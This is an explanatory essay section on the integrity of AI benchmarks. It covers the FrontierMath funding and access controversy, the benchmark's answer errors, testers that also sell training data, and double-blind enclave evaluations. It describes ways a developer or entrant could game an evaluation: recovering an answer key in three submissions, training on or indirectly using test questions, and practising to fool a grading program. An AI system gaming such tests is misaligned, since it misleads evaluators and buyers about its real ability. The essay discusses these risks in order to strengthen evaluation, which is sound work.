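An objection to publishing test questions is that they can contaminate training data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that developers can filter questions out more easily if they know what the questions are. This helps developers who want to avoid contamination, but it doesn't stop a developer who wants a higher score from training on the questions.

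Releasing results for each question while the questions are still in use also lets entrants recover the answer key faster. An entrant who sees these results on the medical exam can recover the key in three submissions instead of up to 201, by answering A to every question, then B, then C. Any question marked wrong all three times has the answer D.

Both sides make concessions. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that outside researchers can't verify results or study a model's errors when the questions are hidden. They also say secrecy alone isn't enough, so evaluators have to keep rotating the questions. Advocates of item-level release accept held-out questions, access limited to registered researchers, and publication after a fixed delay. They admit that nobody has yet established how well these safeguards will work over time. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether an evaluator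 has to justify hiding a question or releasing it.

### FrontierMath: who owned the questions

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, has had trouble with access to its questions and with errors in them. Epoch announced it in November 2024. In December, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored 25 per cent, compared with a previous best of 2 per cent. Epoch did not disclose until around then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

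Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms the next month. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the problems and solutions for all but a planned held-out set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models, but it couldn't share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. It had also needed OpenAI's permission to publicly disclose the company's involvement.

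The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but many didn't know. Most believed only Epoch would use their problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said the organization should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership from the start. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part.

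OpenAI had only verbally agreed not to train on the problems. A commenter on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* points out that a promise not to train still permits other uses. For example, a developer could use the problems to check whether a separate model grades reasoning steps correctly, then use that model in training.

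OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development. There is no direct evidence that it did, and some permitted uses would have had limited effects. For example, if OpenAI had tested 27 equally good versions of o3 on 250 problems and reported the best, luck would have added only about 5 points to a score of 25 per cent, far too little to explain a rise from 2 to 25. But Epoch couldn't rule out more serious misuse. Its project lead believed OpenAI's figure was accurate, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it without running its own test on the held-out problems.

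Besiroglu had described the held-out set as an extra safeguard, but Epoch said in its clarification that it was still finalising the set. OpenAI would own these problems too and receive their statements, but not their solutions. A company with the statements could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

The set also has only 50 problems, so a score of 25 per cent has a standard error of about 6 points. The test could have exposed a model whose honest score was still near 2 per cent, but it could not reliably have exposed one whose honest score was 15 per cent.

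### FrontierMath: what was wrong with the answers

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June update addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all scores rose after these errors were corrected, while the rankings stayed similar. Someone choosing between two models based on their original FrontierMath scores would probably have made the same choice, but would have substantially underestimated how much mathematics AI could do. If the scoring had rejected the right answer to every faulty problem, no model that gave only correct answers could have scored above 58 per cent. Claude Fable 5 scored 87 per cent on the main part of the corrected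 version.

This is good evidence for the item-level side. The errors remained for about a year and a half in a benchmark that few outsiders could inspect, and its owner was one of the companies it tested. Publishing the construct and the scoring rule wouldn't have exposed them, because the rule was simple and the faults were in individual problems. However, Epoch found the errors itself without publishing the problems, so finding them required careful review more than full openness.

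OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath. Epoch's newer benchmarks depend less on secret answers because nobody knows the answers yet. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved in August 2026. AI systems have to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof. Someone could still make a problem easier by translating it into Lean incorrectly.

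Another Epoch AI benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, consists of unsolved problems and uses programs to check proposed solutions. Epoch offers everyone access to these programs for a fee, on the same terms. This would be a serious problem if a program were carelessly written, because a buyer could practise fooling it. But if the check is complete, a buyer can get an answer accepted only by solving the problem. The drawback is that each solution leaves the benchmark with one fewer problem.

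### Testers that also sell training data

A tester can have a conflict of interest without sharing any questions. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini worry about companies that both sell training data and run private tests. Truong and colleagues apply this concern to Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers and ranks models on SEAL.

The conflict can affect both the questions and the scoring, even without a leak or any dishonesty. If Scale's experts write training material for a client and also write test questions, the two may share subjects, formats and typical solutions. The client's model then benefits from training on the test task. If the same people write training examples and judge models' answers, a model trained on their work may have learned what they like.

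Truong and colleagues describe these risks but don't measure them. SEAL takes some precautions, such as excluding models that may have seen its prompts before. A company that doesn't sell training data could provide a stronger check by writing equivalent questions and grading the answers with its own judges. If scores fell more for Scale's clients than for other developers, that would suggest the conflict of interest affects SEAL's results.

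Scale has since built a secret test with the US government. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. CAISSI, the government's testing centre, was previously called CAISI. Unlike Scale, it doesn't sell training data, but Scale still helped write a test for an industry that includes its customers.

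Scale has tried DualChem on about 30 leading models. Testing a proprietary model usually means sending each question to its developer's servers, where the developer could record it. Evaluators have relied on contracts and on "zero-logging" promises, under which the developer agrees not to store the questions. They can't easily check whether a developer keeps such a promise, and a single accidental copy could end up in a later model's training data.

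### Testing without showing either side's secrets

The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but developers rarely hand over the weights of their best models. On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a way around the problem. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the method, which hides the model's weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer.

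The method uses a secure enclave, a protected environment in which the processor encrypts everything in memory. Not even the company that runs the data centre should be able to read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the procedure:

1. One party starts the enclave, which gives it the power to switch the enclave off but no view of what is inside.
2. The processor computes a hash of the software in the enclave and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
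3. Both parties check the signature and compare the hash with that of the software they agreed to run. This step is called attestation.
4. The developer sends in the model, and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted.
5. Each party reviews the other's code. The enclave runs the test only if both approve, and then releases the agreed results.

The review is difficult because the code may contain trade secrets. Each side can therefore hide parts of its code, as long as software confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list. These functions can do calculations but can't send data out of the enclave.

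Earlier projects had tried parts of this. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for developers and auditors who don't trust each other. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* mentions a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AISI that used only a public model and public questions. OpenMined, a non-profit, wrote the software that coordinates the exchange.

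The 2026 pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, on two secret sets of prompts. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used reserve prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

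Trask and colleagues put the extra computing cost at less than 5 per cent. Legal agreements and code review took far more effort.

The pilot still required considerable trust in Google:

- Some of Google's code remained proprietary, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it or confirm that it used only approved functions. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code and get an identical copy, so they couldn't fully confirm what the hash stood for.
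- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

The arrangement probably protects well against accidental leaks, because the prompts never enter Google's ordinary logs. It protects less well against a developer determined to cheat, especially one that also owns the data centre. People from Google and its partners in the pilot wrote the report, so it isn't an independent assessment.

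Enclaves can also have security flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of a system that uses enclaves to run AI features on private messages. The security company found 28 problems, including eight severe ones that could have let attackers bypass the privacy protections.

Even a perfect enclave would only keep this year's questions out of next year's training data. It wouldn't prevent practice on similar questions or correct a wrong answer key or careless grading.

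### Auditors and retired questions

Someone outside the project can check the answer key without making it public. An auditor who read ten random FrontierMath problems before the corrections would have had a more than 99 per cent chance of picking at least one faulty problem. Checking them would still have been slow, because a typical problem takes a specialist hours. Rarer errors require a larger sample. If four of the medical exam's 100 answers are wrong, an auditor who checks 20 has about a 60 per cent chance of coming across one.

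The auditor should be free to publish a test's flaws, even if the questions stay secret. FrontierMath's contract would have made this difficult, since Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to show the problems to anyone else. An auditor who depends on the tester or the tested company for future work also has a reason to be lenient.

Once evaluators stop using a set of questions, they can let others check it by releasing the questions with the key, the models' answers and the scores, as advocates of item-level reporting recommend. To prove that nobody has quietly corrected the key, the evaluator can publish a hash of the file containing the questions and key before the test. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, because nobody could guess a file of 100 long questions the way they could guess a single answer letter. When the evaluator releases the file, anyone can hash it and check that the result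 matches the published hash.

The drawback is that outsiders find errors late. If the medical examiners retire 25 random questions a year, outsiders will see on average one of the four wrong answers in the first year, and may not see the last one until the fourth year. By then, hospitals will have bought systems based on the scores. An auditor who reads all 100 questions before the exam could find the errors in time.
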